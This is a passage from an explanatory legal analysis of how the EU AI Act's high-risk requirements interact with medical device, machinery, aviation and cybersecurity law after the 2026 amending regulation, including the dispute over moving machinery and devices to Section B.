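MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical device manufacturers, had asked for more than merged paperwork. It wanted a single pathway, with the AI requirements placed inside the device regulations. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), published on the day of the political agreement, it complained that industrial AI had received an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not. A month later, MedTech Europe (2026) repeated that its approach would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping high standards.

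Others share part of the complaint. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* says many manufacturers are unsure where the AI Act ends and the Medical Device Regulation begins, and that important standards are missing. After the amending regulation, experts at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 still wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

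In recital 37, legislators wrote that the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency. In their view, it complements the product laws "without duplicating them", and companies can use Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) to limit the burden.

The first part of this answer is sound for much of what the AI Act adds. MDCG agrees that the device regulations do not explicitly address AI-specific risks, and the existing files for the nodule software have gaps, such as the origin of the training scans. But the claim that nothing is duplicated goes too far, because both laws require risk management over the whole lifecycle, representative data and protection against cyberattacks. A manufacturer therefore has to compare two sets of similar rules line by line before it can merge anything. According to Recital 5 of the same regulation,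 product laws may sometimes give equivalent protection, which is why legislators added the power in Article 2(13) to limit requirements. The Commission has also proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes.

### Guidelines and joint standards still to come

The new Article 96(1)(g) requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3). They are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duty starts for AI in regulated products. The guidelines must aim to avoid duplication and minimise additional burdens, and the Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies. They could help the maker of the nodule software decide how far an existing risk file already satisfies Article 9. Point (g) does not mention Article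 43(3), so the guidelines may not resolve the questions about self-assessment and the powers of notified bodies.

In its November 2025 proposal for the amending regulation, the European Commission said that guidance on applying the AI Act alongside other EU laws was in preparation. No draft of the guidelines under point (g) seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The amended Article 40(2) also requires the Commission to request joint standards "without undue delay". These would help a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and the law covering its product, perhaps with one test method or one documentation format. The request can include other kinds of standardisation document, but these would give no presumption of conformity.

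The Commission does not appear to have made this request yet, and Article 40(2) sets no deadline for the work. Under recital 21, the standards bodies should base the joint standards on harmonised standards already listed for the AI Act and the product laws. Almost all the AI Act standards are still in development, so the joint ones are likely to come last, and manufacturers may have to merge their first files without them.

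## When sectoral product law limits or replaces the AI Act's requirements

A provider that merges its procedures under Article 8(2) still has to meet every Section 2 requirement. Under three other provisions, a different law can take the place of some or all of those requirements:

| Provision | Systems covered | Effect on the Section 2 requirements | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
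| Article 2(13) | High-risk AI in products under Section A laws | The Commission can limit specific requirements | No limits yet |
| Article 42(3) | High-risk AI within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act | Meeting that law can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 | In the text, but Article 15 does not apply yet |
| Article 2(2) | High-risk AI in products under Section B laws, including machinery since July 2026 | No direct effect; the product law needs its own version | No machinery version yet |

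### Limits set by the Commission

The 2026 amending regulation added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and specific obligations in Articles 17 to 25, for high-risk AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Commission can do this only if the product law protects "health, safety or fundamental rights" at least as well as the requirement concerned, and the limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

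The word "or" makes the second condition important. Device law may protect patients' health as well as Article 9 does, but Article 9 also covers fundamental rights. If the Commission stopped applying Article 9 to medical devices altogether, it could argue that equivalent protection of health met the first condition, but it would struggle to meet the second. Article 2(13) allows limits "to the extent that" the conditions hold, so the Commission could instead limit only the part of Article 9 on health risks.

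The Commission must set these limits in delegated acts, which it adopts under a power granted by Parliament and the Council. Each act must specify the AI systems concerned, the requirements it limits, the conditions and the scope of the limit. Providers cannot apply Article 2(13) on their own judgement. The maker of the lung-nodule software must comply with Article 9 in full unless a delegated act covers its software, even if it believes that its device file makes Article 9 unnecessary.

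The Commission must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council can each block an act by objecting within three months of receiving it, and either can extend that period by another three months. An act adopted on the last day might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the duty starts for AI in regulated products. No draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

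The Commission may not limit Article 8 or Article 16, so a system will still have to meet whatever remains of Section 2, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 16 will still make the provider responsible for this, for the conformity assessment and for the CE marking, and the provider can still be fined for a breach. A hospital that uses the nodule software will keep its duties as a deployer, because those are in Article 26.

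Article 8(1) probably does not restore in full a requirement that has been limited under Article 2(13), even though the requirement is still "laid down in this Section". If it did, Article 2(13) would have no effect on Articles 9 to 15.

### Cybersecurity under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. According to recital 19 of the amending regulation, those conditions require both the system and the manufacturer's processes to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. Article 42(3) applies only in so far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the requirements of Article 15. It does not depend on a Commission decision.

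Suppose a company sells a connected toy with a high-risk AI system. Its declaration covers secure updates and unauthorised access, but not the manipulation of training data, which Article 15 also addresses. The company must still show that it has dealt with that risk. It must also show that the system is accurate and robust, because Article 42(3) covers only cybersecurity.

Legislators copied the rule in Article 42(3) from the Cyber Resilience Act to make it more visible, according to recital 19, and did not intend to change how the two laws fit together.

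### How Section B works

Article 8 does not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B laws, such as aircraft. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to these systems, mainly the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new rule on real-world testing and the final provisions in Articles 102 to 112. The systems are still classified as high-risk, but the Section 2 requirements apply to them only if the product law contains its own version of them.

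For civil aviation, the Commission must take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components. The amending regulation extended this duty by adding a paragraph to each of seven articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a technical correction. The new paragraphs set no deadline and do not specify how closely the aviation rules must match the AI Act.

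Article 8 keeps an indirect role through the new Article 60a, under which member states may allow providers to test AI in Section B products in real-world conditions to check whether the AI conforms to Articles 8 to 15.

### Machinery moves to Section B

In March 2026, Parliament adopted a position that would have moved all the laws in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The Council wanted the AI Act and medical device law to apply in parallel, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. In the deal of 7 May, negotiators moved only machinery to Section B. They had also considered exempting medical devices and toys, but left those exemptions out of the compromise, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026).

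The instructions for machinery are stricter than those for aviation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. These must reflect the relevant Section 2 requirements and the AI Act's rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duty starts for products in Section A.

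Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a machinery act, and either can extend the period to four. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the act by early April 2028. Manufacturers would then have little time to adapt to the final text.

Until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act. Under the new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, systems that comply with these standards or specifications are presumed to meet the AI requirements in that regulation's Annex III. The presumption is of little use so far, because the Commission has not yet added those requirements to the annex and most of the AI Act standards are unfinished.

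### The dispute over the machinery change

The European Trade Union Confederation fears that workers will be less safe as a result. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out its concerns and describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI system should detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake just in time. No record shows whether the fault was in the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself.

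The Section 2 requirements on data, accuracy and logging address several of these failures. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations for AI and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. They accept that AI Act standards will provide some continuity, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline and to show how it will carry over each safeguard.

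Annex III of the Machinery Regulation already requires certain machines with "self-evolving" control systems to record data on safety-related decisions. But those records serve only to show an authority that the machine complies, so they might not help the driver or a safety representative find out what went wrong.

According to recital 42, applying both laws to machinery might create overlaps, and the specific nature of machinery justifies putting the AI requirements in the sector's own law. Legislators set the 2028 deadline to "avoid a legal gap".

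Device manufacturers make a similar case for sectoral rules. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that the risk to a patient is inseparable from the device, so device law should govern the AI too. It gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The manufacturer must already show clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

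The point about inseparable risk also applies to the forklift, because stopping in time depends on the brakes and the load as well as the AI. But the point about a separate procedure is weaker, because Article 43(3) already makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment under the product law.

Moving machinery to Section B does not remove any protection before August 2028. The same regulation postponed the duty until then for all AI in regulated products, so it would not yet have applied to forklifts even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The "two-year limbo" that Ståhl and Romani describe is therefore mainly uncertainty about the future rules. But if the Commission misses the deadline, there will be a gap in protection, because the amending regulation does not apply Section 2 to machinery in the meantime.

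A gap could also arise even if the Commission acts on time. It has to decide which requirements are "relevant", and a short clause on training data might "reflect" Article 10 without matching its detail. The Commission can add only health and safety requirements, while Section 2 also protects fundamental rights. That difference should matter little for a forklift's automatic braking system, because one that fails to recognise wheelchair users is unsafe as well as discriminatory. It could matter more for machines whose errors disadvantage people without injuring them.

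Enforcement will also change, because the AI Act's fines do not apply to high-risk AI under Section B. Penalties will depend on machinery law instead. No draft of the machinery act seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Whether medical devices will follow

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 16 December 2025, would simplify the rules on medical devices. Its Article 4 would also move the Medical Device Regulation and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) from Section A to Section B. The May 2026 deal on the AI Act left both regulations in Section A, but legislators are still considering the device proposal, which is a separate bill.

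Parliament's health committee has approved its revisions and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The version before Parliament may no longer include the move to Section B.

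The move was still disputed in the autumn. In September the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned against using the device reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*. In October six European organisations, including MedTech Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, asked Parliament and the Council for a single regulatory path, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026). The move would also need the agreement of the Council, which opposed it in the negotiations on the AI Act.

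If the move became law, neither paragraph of Article 8 would apply directly to medical devices. The maker of the nodule software would no longer have two sets of requirements to merge under Article 8(2). Limits under Article 2(13) and the guidelines due in 2027 would not apply to its software either, because both concern Section A products.

The Section 2 requirements could still return through device law. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* explains that a proposed Article 5(8) of the Medical Device Regulation would require the Commission to take them into account when adopting delegated and implementing acts. The proposal is closer to the aviation rule than to the machinery rule, under which the Commission must write the requirements into the product law by a fixed date.

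Parliament considered the same move during the AI Act negotiations. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned then that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without "meaningful high-risk obligations". MedTech Europe denies that the move would reduce oversight, arguing that the checks would take place under device law. But device law does not yet contain all the same checks. Until the Commission added the missing ones, the maker of the nodule software would have less explicit duties on training data and event logs.

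The proposal could exempt some software from Article 8 even if medical devices stay in Section A. It would lower the risk class of certain software, and some class I devices need no notified body. Taylor Wessing notes that AI in such a device may not be high-risk under the product route. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would end up in class I, because the proposed wording could put software in class IIa merely because it is used in "non-serious situations".
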